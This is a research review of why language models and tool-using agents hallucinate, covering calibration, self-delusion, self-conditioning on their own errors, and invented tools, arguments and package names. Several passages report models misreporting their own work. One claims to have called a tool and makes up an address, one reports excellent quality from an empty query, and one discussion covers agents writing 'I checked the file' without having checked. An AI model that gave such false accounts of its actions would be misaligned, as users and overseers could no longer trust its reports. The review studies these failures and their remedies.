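The model learned the unknown facts slowly. At the point of best performance, after five to ten passes through the data, it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown ones from the training set made almost no difference at that point. The damage came with longer training. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% on the test questions at its best point and 25.8% after 50 passes. On questions that the pretrained model had answered reliably, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Across all the runs, a simple formula fitted test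 accuracy well:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a fraction of the training set. If the set is half known and half unknown examples, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 41%, and learning the unknown half as well should lower its score to about 36%.

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and on Llama 3.1 8B, and found the same pattern in all three. The smallest model's accuracy on familiar questions outside the training set reached 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When they trained it only on known facts, its accuracy stayed at about 96%.

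The researchers then tested whether this happens because the model learns a habit of answering without knowledge or because it runs out of storage. If it were habit, any unknown facts should do similar harm. If it were storage, the harm should depend on the number of facts. The researchers invented places and assigned each to a real country, giving some places city-like names such as "Bergadena", made from pieces of real names, and others random codes. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had dropped by 39 points with the city-like names and by at most 4 with the codes. The model learned all the new facts in both cases, so neither a general habit nor a lack of storage explains the difference.

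Their explanation is interference between similar names. In a simplified model of memory, a vector k represents each place and a vector u each country. One training step on a new place and its country, a, changes the score of country y for an old place by

η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

Here η is the size of the training step, ū is the average country vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how closely two vectors point the same way. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of Greece for Milan, because Bergadena and Milan have similar vectors. A random code's vector overlaps little with Milan's, so teaching the model that the code is in Greece has little effect on its answer for Milan.

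Kaplan and colleagues tested only questions that the pretrained model answered consistently, so their results show why tuning makes a model forget facts it once knew, but not how it responds to questions it could never answer. For those questions, *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) supports the older idea of a learned habit. It found that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions resemble the answers given to unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data.

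Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that the harm can occur in fewer than 50 passes. They invented people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study, and taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about some of them before fine-tuning. After three passes over data in which one kind of fact, such as the university, was entirely new, accuracy on that kind of fact fell by more than half. A few new facts did more harm when the data contained no known facts of the same kind. Adding a small amount of known material late in training repaired much of the damage.

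Realistic data have a milder effect. Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. Accuracy on familiar facts ended 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below where it started. Updating only the attention layers limited the drop from the peak to 0.9 points, though the model followed instructions slightly less well. Penalising the model for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself limited the drop to 1.7 points without making it worse at following instructions.

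### How tuning affects calibration

Forgetting makes answers wrong, but a model could still give those answers with low confidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured how instruction tuning changes this confidence. They gave pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of six models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and compared the probability of each option with how often it was right. The calibration error is the average gap between the two. For example, if options with a probability of 90% are right 60% of the time, the gap is 0.3.

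| Model | Accuracy, pretrained → tuned | Calibration error, pretrained → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% → 58% | 0.06 → 0.42 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% → 73% | 0.04 → 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% → 69% | 0.07 → 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% → 74% | 0.10 → 0.25 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% → 83% | 0.04 → 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% → 79% | 0.06 → 0.11 |

Every model became more accurate and worse calibrated, and in each family the smaller model ended with the larger calibration error. Three pairs are too few to establish a rule about size. The chat format, which labels each turn as the user's or the assistant's, accounted for a small part of the increase in calibration error. The label also affected confidence directly. On a scale from "very low" to "very high", Qwen3 4B rated its confidence in an answer 42 points higher when the researchers presented the answer as the model's own than when they presented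 the same answer as the user's. This matters for agents because they reread their own output at every step.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied preference training separately from the rest of instruction tuning. They gave reward models based on Llama 3 8B and Tulu 2 7B two copies of the same answer, one with a high confidence score added and one with a low score. Both models consistently rated the confident copy higher, even when the answer was bad. Chat models also gave high confidence scores far more often after preference training than before it.

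RLHF's effect on calibration error was less clear than the paper suggests. In Llama 3 8B, RLHF lowered the error in nine of twelve comparisons, largely because accuracy rose towards the model's already high confidence. When Mistral 7B answered directly, the error rose on five of six tests, but by less than two points each time. The evidence that reward models prefer confident answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that this preference always worsens calibration.

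*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) made a cleaner comparison by training Qwen3-4B on the same data with different methods. Supervised fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. The supervised fine-tuning loss, like the pretraining loss, is lowest when each answer's probability matches how often it is correct. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) points out that RLHF and DPO have no term that penalises inaccurate stated confidence. If the reward model also gives higher scores to confident wording, a model maximises its reward by overstating its confidence.

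### A teacher that has seen the answer

Supervised training can still teach overconfidence if the examples are overconfident. In a recent form of distillation, the teacher and student are the same model, but the teacher's prompt also includes a correct solution or a demonstration. The student is given only the question and learns to match the teacher's probabilities. When the teacher writes "Confidence: 1.0", the solution in its prompt justifies that confidence, but the student learns to write the same thing without having the solution.

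Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, measured the effect of distillation on Qwen3-8B in a test of tool use. Average stated confidence rose from 0.971 to 0.996, and accuracy rose from 64.7% to 67.6%. The gap between confidence and accuracy was 32 points both before and after, although the paper describes the change as worsening overconfidence. The model was already far too confident, but its confidence scores became less useful for telling correct answers from wrong ones. Before distillation, a correct answer received a higher score than a wrong one in 40% of pairs. Afterwards it did so in only 9%, mostly because the scores were tied near 1.0. For Olmo-3-7B, this figure rose from 35% to 50% on the same test. In Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, average confidence stayed near 1.0 after distillation at every size.

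Zhang and colleagues' remedy was to replace one number in the training examples, the teacher's confidence, with the student's success rate over several attempts at each question. After this training, Qwen3-8B's average confidence on the tool-use test was 0.70, and its accuracy was 71%. The method requires a reliable way to check the attempts during training.

### Tuning that teaches doubt

The same training methods can train a model to express more doubt. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B to state their confidence. One learned from the model's own earlier statements, and the other from a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to estimate whether its answer will be right. On the hardest tenth of the questions, the original model was right 14% of the time but stated 68% confidence. The copy trained on the model's own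 statements stated 76% confidence, and the copy trained on the probe stated 30%.

Changing the reward also works. Suppose a model is right with probability p and states a confidence r. If the reward counts only correctness, r has no effect on it and can drift upwards. A Brier penalty is the squared difference between r and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its expected value is

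p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

and this is smallest when r = p. A model that is right 60% of the time pays 0.24 on average if it states 60%, and 0.40 if it claims certainty. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several rewards on Qwen2.5 3B, Qwen3 4B and the small Gemma 4 E2B. Rewarding correctness alone gave the most overconfident models. Qwen2.5 3B was well calibrated after training with Brier-type rewards, and the other two showed similar trends.

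Examples can also teach a model to decline. The 2024 work on unfamiliar examples proposes replacing their answers with "I don't know" so that the model later gives that response to unfamiliar questions. Tool-use data can include refusals in the same way. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested the open Tülu 3 models after each stage of tuning. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO mostly made them better at abstaining, but supervised fine-tuning made them much worse at noticing when a question lacked necessary details. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers then reduced abstention. Tülu 3 models range from 8 to 405 billion parameters, so these results alone do not show what happens in small models.

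According to these results, the fault lies in the data and the reward. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that developers leave it uncorrected because training improves what they measure, and they seldom measure calibration or give credit for abstaining.

### From questions to agents

There is direct evidence that small models copy the style of the answers they are tuned on, forget facts after training on new ones, and have higher calibration error after tuning. Other parts of the explanation are inferences. A small model knows fewer facts than a large one, so more of the same set of answers should be new to it, and training on them should do more harm. The experiments on new facts controlled the share of unknown examples and did not test this. Leng and colleagues did not test whether reward models score confident answers higher because human raters prefer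 them, though crowd workers' high ratings of models that imitate ChatGPT make that plausible.

Applying these findings to agents is also largely an inference, because nearly all of the experiments used single questions. The tool-use test in *The Illusion of Certainty* measured stated confidence, not whether the model invented tool results. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that whether a small student agent inherits its teacher's calibration is largely untested, and gives two reasons to expect that the student would not. Small errors lead the student into situations that the teacher's runs never contained, and a confidence estimate fitted to the teacher will be too high wherever the teacher could have recovered but the student cannot.

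## Why a model that acts mistakes its own output for evidence

When a chat model answers a single question, almost everything in its context was written by people. An agent's context also holds its own earlier calls and messages. Pretraining teaches a model to draw conclusions from earlier text, which works because people's words usually reflect what they knew. A model's own guess adds no information about the world, and treating it as evidence is an error called self-delusion. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a theoretical report from DeepMind, explains why even a model that predicts its training data perfectly can make this error.

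### The prize and the frog

In their smallest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

The model predicts the expert well. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of one half. Once the expert opens box 1, the model predicts a prize with certainty, and it is right. When the model has to choose instead, it picks a box at random, say box 1. Its context then looks exactly as it did when the expert opened box 1, so the model again predicts a prize with certainty, but the real chance is one half.

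Causal inference uses different notation for the two cases. P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o after seeing the expert take action a (conditioning on the action). P(o | do(a)) is the probability of o when someone without the expert's knowledge sets the action to a (intervening). Here P(prize | box 1) = 1 and P(prize | do(box 1)) = 1/2.

If θ stands for the hidden fact, in this case the position of the prize, the two updates are

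P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The second line omits P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would choose a if θ were true. An expert's choice is evidence about θ, but the model chose without knowing θ, so its choice is not evidence and the factor must be omitted. The outcome o stays in both lines because an agent can still learn from the result of its action.

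Self-delusion can survive evidence against it. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best machine plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. When a model that conditions on its own choices plays machine 3, the choice alone multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any other machine, by six (0.6/0.1). A loss then cuts those odds to a third (0.25/0.75), so a losing play still doubles them overall. In one run, this model played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, although machine 1 was the best. It settled on a wrong machine in two of its three runs. In three other runs, the model treated its choices as interventions and was mostly playing machine 1 by the end.

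### A padlock with five unknown switches

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on a small neural network in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*. In their game, a padlock has 15 two-way switches, which start in random positions. The player flips one switch per turn, and the lock opens when all 15 match a secret code. The first ten settings in the code are always the same, and the last five are random in each game.

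The network learned from games played by experts who knew the whole code and opened every lock within 15 flips. The records show the flips and the success but not the code. The network can learn the first ten positions, but it has to guess the last five. In the expert games, the lock always opened once the player had finished with those five switches, so the network predicts that it will also open after its own guess. Five switches have 2⁵ = 32 settings, so a guess has a 1 in 32 chance (about 3%) of being right. Douglas and colleagues point out that training a larger network on more expert games would not help, because the network already predicts the experts correctly.

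They then let the trained network play, labelled each game as a failure if the lock stayed shut, and fine-tuned the network on these games. The flips in the expert games depend on the code, but the last five flips in the network's own games are independent of it, so the records of those games show how often a guess works.

| Training | Delusion measure | Locks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Expert games | 1.3863 | 16.3% |
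| Expert games, then the network's own games | 0.1773 | 17.1% |
| Random games only | not given | 0.05% |

The delusion measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It compares the network's prediction that the lock will open with the true chance. A perfect prediction scores zero, while certainty that an event with a one in four chance will happen scores ln 4, or 1.386.

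Fine-tuning reduced the measure almost eightfold, but the network opened only slightly more locks than before. It had learned that its guesses often fail, which didn't help it work out the code. The success rates are well above 3%, presumably because a player who flips one switch at a time tries several settings in each game.

Ortega and colleagues had proposed a more demanding remedy. After the model acts, an expert who knows the hidden fact supplies the action they would have taken at that point. Training pushes the model towards the expert's action, but the run continues from the model's own action. Recorded demonstrations cannot provide this, because no expert is there to respond to what the model did. The method of Douglas and colleagues needs only a way to check whether the model's action worked.

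### "I checked the file"

Douglas and colleagues give the example of a language model that does not know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Its context then contains a statement that Maxwell is the author. People who wrote such statements in the training text usually knew who the author was, so the model continues as if its guess were known to be true.

The same reasoning suggests how an agent might learn to report checks it never made. Suppose its training examples include runs in which a person or larger model opened a file and then wrote "I checked the file and the total is correct". The small model can learn that this sentence follows a check if the record includes the opening of the file and its contents. But if the person looked at the file in another window, the record contains only the sentence, and the small model learns to write it without checking. Once the sentence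 is in its context, the model may treat it as evidence of a check and go on to describe the findings. For example, a warehouse agent that writes "I checked the Leeds stock" would most naturally continue with a number, even if it never looked one up.

This is an inference from the theory. Ortega and colleagues did not test chat agents, and Douglas and colleagues name full-scale language models as the next step for their experiments. Some developers remove such examples from their training data. *AgentOmnia* (2026) describes a filter that discards runs in which the assistant relies on information it could not see. Of the runs whose writer was given no hidden guidance, 95.8% to 98.5% passed, depending on the dataset. These rates describe the training data, not the trained model's behaviour.

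Ortega and colleagues note that self-delusion occurs only when there is a hidden confounder, a fact the model cannot see that influenced both the expert's action and the outcome. If the model can see where the prize is, conditioning and intervening give the same prediction. The effect is also negligible if the model's observations reveal nearly everything the expert knew. Recording every tool call and output in the training data should therefore largely prevent self-delusion. When the database has returned 14, the agent does not need to infer the stock from its own words. The risk should be greatest when the agent has called no tool or received an empty result.

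As another defence, a model could in principle learn to give no weight as evidence to text that the chat format labels as its own. Ordinary tuning does not seem to teach this, since Qwen3 4B was more confident in answers labelled as its own.

*Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "delusion" differently, to mean a wrong answer in which the model is more confident than it is, on average, in its correct ones. When confidence was measured by the probability of the generated text, 7.3% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers on TriviaQA were delusions. Models asked to reconsider stuck to these answers more often than to other wrong ones. Such high confidence can come from training data alone, whereas self-delusion requires the model to have produced the supposed evidence itself.

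### Thirty steps at 98%

An invented warehouse code stays in the context for the rest of the run, so errors matter more as runs get longer. The usual calculation assumes that every step succeeds with the same probability p, that steps are independent and that the agent never corrects an error. A run of t steps then succeeds with probability pᵗ. With p = 0.98 and t = 30,

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

so an agent that is right 98% of the time at each step completes only about 55% of its 30-step runs without an error. The chance falls below one half at step ln 0.5 / ln 0.98, which rounds up to 35. At 99% per step it does so at step 69, so a gain of one percentage point doubles the length of run that the agent can manage.

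Real runs break these assumptions, so they can succeed more or less often than the formula predicts. If half of an agent's tasks are easy and produce no errors, and the other half have 96% reliability per step, the average is still 98%, but about 65% of 30-step runs succeed because the errors are concentrated in the hard tasks. An agent also does better than the formula predicts if it notices and corrects rejected calls, and worse if its accuracy drops as the context grows.

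An agent may also become more likely to err once it has made a mistake. This would not change the chance of a flawless run, because the effect begins only after the first error, but it would add errors to the other runs. If the first error comes at step 10 of 30, an error rate of 2% per step leads to an average of 0.4 further errors in the remaining 20 steps. If the first error raises the rate to 10%, the average is two.

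### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, looked for this effect in a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists 100 five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. They tested Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models of 4 to 27 billion, first without written reasoning. All but the two 4-billion-parameter models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best model, Qwen3 32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, equivalent to an average reliability of about 95% per turn.

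To separate the effect of errors from the effect of length, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, set the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated its last total properly, even if that total was wrong. With an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

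Larger models stayed accurate over more turns. Models of more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. Their accuracy still fell as the researchers added errors to the history, so size did not remove self-conditioning.

When the Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. The software also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models worked out each new turn without referring to their old answers. Gemma 3 models that were asked to think step by step wrote out their steps but still got worse. Instructions to recheck the earlier totals helped Gemma 3 at first, but the extra text filled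 its context sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models often made mistakes when rechecking.

The difficulty of each step matters too. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested Qwen3 models of the same sizes and found that a counter rising by one each turn stayed correct where the running total failed.

Evidence from realistic agent tasks is less exact. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs annotated by another team. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a shopping test) and 48% on ALFWorld (a text simulation of household tasks). They acknowledge that deciding which steps were correct is subjective in such tasks, and they do not break the figures down by model.

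Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) found in *Pigeonholing* that small chat models also copy specific wrong answers. They asked seven models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, multiple-choice science questions after inserting a wrong answer into the conversation as the model's own earlier reply. They picked the wrong answer at random, so the model often would not have given it unprompted. When Llama 3.1 8B then answered wrongly, it repeated the inserted answer 64% of the time after two such replies and 77% after ten. For Gemma 2 2B, the share rose from 45% to 98%. Choosing randomly among the three wrong options would give 33%.

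The models also became more certain. Entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers are spread, is 2 when all four options are equally likely and 0 when the model always picks the same one. Qwen3 4B's entropy fell from 0.78 with no planted answers to 0.02 with ten.

Training on conversations with planted errors helped. With three wrong replies in its context, Gemma 2 2B answered 55% of school science questions correctly. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to 71%, and reinforcement learning with planted errors raised it to 88%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test that the training did not cover, the three scores were 8%, 11% and 17%. The trained models were better at ignoring wrong answers in the context, but they did not reliably get better at correcting their own mistakes over several attempts.

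### Repeating a failed call

A small model can become more likely to repeat a tool call after the call fails, even with the error message in its context. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested this on six instruction-tuned models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. It compared the probability of each failed call with that of three alternatives, one of them correct. On average, the failed call's share of the four calls' combined probability rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% after the harness had recorded the call and its error message.

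Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. Most of the increase remained, and he attributes 83% of the effect to the text of the call itself. The models were mainly copying a string in their context, regardless of what the tool had reported about it. Larger models in the same family copied less. Telling the model not to repeat failed calls did not help, but replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect.

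An agent's retries are therefore not independent. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 87.5% of the time, but a model that keeps writing the same call gains nothing from the extra attempts. Larger models do this too. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash, planning one step at a time, repeated an identical call in 30 to 45% of cases on two tasks. When it planned the whole task at the start, the rates were 1.9% and 5.9%.

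Copying and self-conditioning are related to self-delusion, but these experiments do not demonstrate it. In the running-total task, the prompt contains the whole dictionary, so no facts are hidden from the model, but the kind of writer it is continuing is. Text with many errors usually comes from someone who makes errors, and Sinha and colleagues compare self-conditioning to a drift towards an error-prone personality. Douglas and colleagues use a card game to show that a model can be misled in a similar way about which player it is imitating. It is still a conjecture that this explains self-conditioning in chat models.

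### Removing errors from the context

If old errors cause new ones, a harness could delete the old ones from the context. Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in the context of Gemma 3 12B, and it stayed accurate for longer. This worked because each step needed only the latest total, which is not true of most agent tasks. But in Gumaan's tests, deleting a failed call and trying again made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because the model saw the same context that had produced the failure and wrote the same call.

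Deletion can also hide errors that still exist outside the context. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, studied this with two large models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They stopped agents that had saved a wrong value, edited the history and let one of the two models continue. With the history unedited, the models got 50% of the next values right. When the history was rewritten so that it showed the agent saving the correct value, accuracy fell to 44%, even though the context now contained the right answer. A truthful note that named the error and gave the correct value raised accuracy to 66%, compared with 51% for a note with no useful content.

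In a second test, the history showed a successful database change that had not happened. The models completed 28% of tasks, compared with 45% when the history correctly showed a failure. Small models may respond differently, but an agent that falsely writes "order placed" leaves a similar record for its own later steps.

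## Choosing unsuitable tools and inventing arguments

An agent can go wrong in its first tool call, before its context contains any errors. To answer the question about kettles in Leeds, the model must decide whether it needs a tool, whether any available tool can supply the figure, and what to write for each argument. *OPAQUETOOLSBENCH* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool as a name, a description, an optional list of parameters and the code that runs, which is the only part the model doesn't see.

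The model uses next-token prediction to choose whether to call a tool, which tool to call, and what arguments to pass. It starts a call by writing an opening marker, and it picks the tool by writing a name. Unless the harness intervenes, the model can name a tool that isn't on the list or write arguments that didn't come from the user.

### When no offered tool fits

*ToolBeHonest* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether models notice that they lack the right tool. Its 700 examples include tasks whose necessary tools are missing and tasks whose tools are too limited. The model has to judge whether the task is solvable, plan a solution and work out which tools are missing. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two leading models of the time, scored 45.3 and 37.0 out of 100. Models went wrong mainly in judging whether the task was solvable, and larger models did not always score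 better.

Developers have since trained many models to reason at length before acting, which can make this error more common. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) built two tests from 296 tools. In one, the user asks for a tool by name but the prompt offers none. In the other, the prompt offers only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both tests, the model should say that it cannot do the task. When a user asked Qwen2.5-7B to find a restaurant's address with `get_restaurant_address`, the model claimed to have used the tool and gave "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

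The table shows how often models invented a tool or a result, or used the wrong tool. Each pair compares either an ordinary instruction-tuned model with a reasoning version, or the same model with its reasoning mode off and on.

| Model | No tool offered | Only an irrelevant tool offered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (2507 version) | 3.4% → 29.4% | 24.0% → 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, distilled from R1 | 34.8% → 74.3% | 54.7% → 78.7% |
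| Llama 3.1 8B, distilled from R1 | 62.5% → 96.3% | 99.7% → 100% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning off and on | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
| DeepSeek 671B, V3 and R1 | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
| Kimi K2, 1 trillion | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |

The reasoning version did worse in every pair, though some differences are tiny. For Qwen3 8B with no tool, the rise from 4.1% to 5.4% amounts to four more answers out of 296. Model family also matters a great deal. Even with reasoning on, Qwen3 8B did far better in the no-tool test than the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B.

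To find the cause, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on tool tasks with reinforcement learning. When the model called tools directly, its error rate when no tool was available rose from 34.8% to 41.4%. When it had to write out its reasoning first, the rate rose to 90.2%. They conclude that the reasoning step matters more than reinforcement learning in general. However, the reasoning model also learned the training task better, with a reward of 0.45 compared with 0.28, so the other model's error rate may have risen less because training changed that model less. Training on school mathematics problems, which don't involve tools, also raised both error rates.

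The researchers then tried two ways to fix the reasoning model. Telling it to use only tools provided in the prompt lowered the no-tool rate just slightly, from 90.2% to 87.5%. Preference training on honest answers lowered the rate to 55.8%, but the reward on the tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34. Reasoning protected Qwen3 models from their own earlier errors in the running-total task, but here it made models more likely to act when they should have stopped.

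Calls to non-existent tools are much rarer in ordinary runs. Akash and Gupta, in *Tool-Existence Hallucination Is Tier-Dependent*, counted them on part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool use. Qwen3 models of six sizes made 14 such calls out of 973. The rate was zero at 0.6 billion parameters, peaked at 1.87% at 14 billion and was zero again at 32 billion, but 14 calls are too few to establish a pattern. Five Anthropic models made none in 2,599 calls. When the harness checked each tool name and returned a structured "tool not found" message if the tool didn't exist, the Qwen3 models' invented calls disappeared. In a smaller test on Qwen3-8B, the message worked equally well when it did not list the real tools.

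### When the right tool has an unfamiliar name

A model can miss a suitable tool because it expects a different name. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked six models for tool calls ten times per request, without showing them a list of tools. On average, a model's most common choice of tool made up 61% to 78% of its answers, so the models had strong preferences even without seeing which tools were available.

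These preferences cause errors when the harness uses other names. For example, a warehouse agent could call `get_stock` when the harness offers the same function as `fetch_item_level`. Llama 3.1 8B chose a wrong or unavailable tool for 22.7% of requests under the original names. When the researchers replaced the correct tool with an equivalent one under a new name, the rate rose to 50.4%. For Qwen3.5 9B, it rose from 19.4% to 47.5%. Four stronger models had lower rates, but these also rose, from 3.9–8.6% to 19.6–31.4%.

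Qi and colleagues also tested five published remedies, three that retrain the model and two that adjust its internal activations. On the original tool list, the remedies lowered the error rate by 8 points on average. On five versions of the list with changed names, descriptions or arguments, or with added lookalike tools, they raised it by 2.7 points on average. No remedy lowered the average error rate across all six lists. The researchers found that the remedies had strengthened the models' existing preferences, which a test on the original list alone would have missed.

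The paper's method uses a small classifier on the model's activations to detect when the model's preference conflicts with the tool list, then increases the model's attention to the list. This lowered the average error rate by 23.6 points. Errors also stayed low when the correct tool already had the name the model preferred, so giving tools conventional names should be a simple precaution.

### A likely code for Leeds

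Once the model has chosen `get_stock`, it has to fill in the required warehouse code, even if neither the user nor the prompt gives one for Leeds. After the model writes the parameter's name and an opening quotation mark, the likely next tokens are the start of a value. Examples of tool calls almost never have a question to the user there, so the model writes something that looks like a warehouse code, such as LDS-01. To ask for the code, it would have had to begin a different reply before opening the call.

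By this argument, invented values should look right for the setting, and *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) reports many that do. The Siemens study used Qwen3-32B, which is well above the small range. During development, a user asked an agent about faults at a factory's bonding station. The database listed the station as S4, but the agent searched for BOND-1 and got no rows. Based on the empty result, it reported that the station's quality was excellent, when the station actually had the highest rate of fault reports on its line that week.

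Chethan then ran a controlled comparison with 72 ordinary questions, one for each of the 12 tools in each of six simulated industries. In one condition, the tools accepted any text as an identifier. The model invented 31 of the 72 identifiers (43%), including TABLET-PRESS-1 in a drug factory and PICK-ZONE-A in a warehouse. Only 14 calls returned correct results. In the other condition, each parameter accepted only values from a list, with information about what each value meant. The model invented no identifiers, and all 72 calls returned correct results.

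The paper is inconsistent about the remaining free-text calls. According to its text, 27 of the 31 invented identifiers produced empty results, which the agent read as "no data available" or "no issues found". In its table, 27 empty results from valid queries form a separate group. Either way, about four in five free-text calls failed to return the right data, so the 43% figure understates how often the agent went wrong.

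The list of allowed values both showed the model which codes exist and ruled out all others. Chethan did not test a free-text tool whose prompt gave examples of valid codes, and concedes that a plain list without the extra information would probably have removed most of the invented identifiers. Five of the six simulated sites had six stations each and the sixth had 14, while a real plant may have thousands of pieces of equipment.

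### Software packages that do not exist

Coding models invent names for packages, the ready-made software that developers install by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If a model recommends a package that does not exist, the installation usually fails. But an attacker can register the invented name first and fill the package with malicious code, a practice known as slopsquatting. An agent that installs its own software could then run that code without anyone having read the package's name.

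*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated a 2024 study with five newer large models and found that between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names in their answers did not exist. The 2024 averages were 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The only open model in the new test, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8%, so Churilov concludes that the gap between open and commercial models has disappeared. But DeepSeek V3.2 has 671 billion parameters, so this result does not show that small open models have caught up. The 2024 study found a rate of 16.1% for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, though newer small models may do better.

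*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) compares small and large open models on a harder test. The user asks for code that uses a nonexistent package or feature, and the model should point this out. Models of up to 7 billion parameters wrote the code anyway in 88% of cases, compared with 61% for models of at least 80 billion. The gap was much wider when the task contradicted a theorem or itself, with rates of 84% and 32%. Dasu and colleagues conclude that models learn what is impossible as they get larger, but not what does not exist. This fits the earlier evidence on storage, since a model cannot use a general rule to work out whether someone has published a package under a given name.

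The models responded more to how plausible a request looked than to whether it could be met. They caught 86% of misspelled package names but wrote code for 94% of the correctly spelled fictional ones. When a user wanted to load settings with `dotenv-vault-lite`, which does not exist, 16 of 17 models accepted the request. DeepSeek V3.2 supplied an installation command, configuration options and a security tip. These rates measure how often a model accepts a user's false name, so they cannot be compared with Churilov's, which count names that models produced themselves.

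A third test used a small model in a working agent. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) gave 300 Python requests to Llama 3.1 8B and checked every package in its code. The model failed to produce acceptable code within two attempts on 28.7% of the requests. This failure rate was zero for routine data engineering and 73% for the prompts most likely to lead to an invented name. The harness passed the failures to Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from the same family, which solved only 14 of 85.

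Some of those failures were probably correct code. Raj and Sahu's checker flagged 179 names, half of which exist on PyPI. It classed that half as suspicious lookalikes, but they include `pil`, flagged 36 times, and `faiss`, flagged 10 times. Programmers install the image library Pillow as `pillow` but import it as `PIL`. The checker collected names from import lines, so it could flag a correct program. Churilov found the same mistake in earlier versions of his own study, and correcting it removed 26 of the 127 names that all five models had seemed to invent.

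### Why a valid value can still be false

A harness can compare each argument with a list of allowed values before it runs the call. Chethan's system rejects BOND-1 and returns the valid station codes, so the agent can try again with S4. The software that picks the tokens can instead prevent the model from writing an invalid value. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) does this for package names. When the model begins an installation command, the software checks each possible next token against a list of real packages and sets its probability to zero if no package name could continue from it. The model can end the name only when it matches an entry in full.

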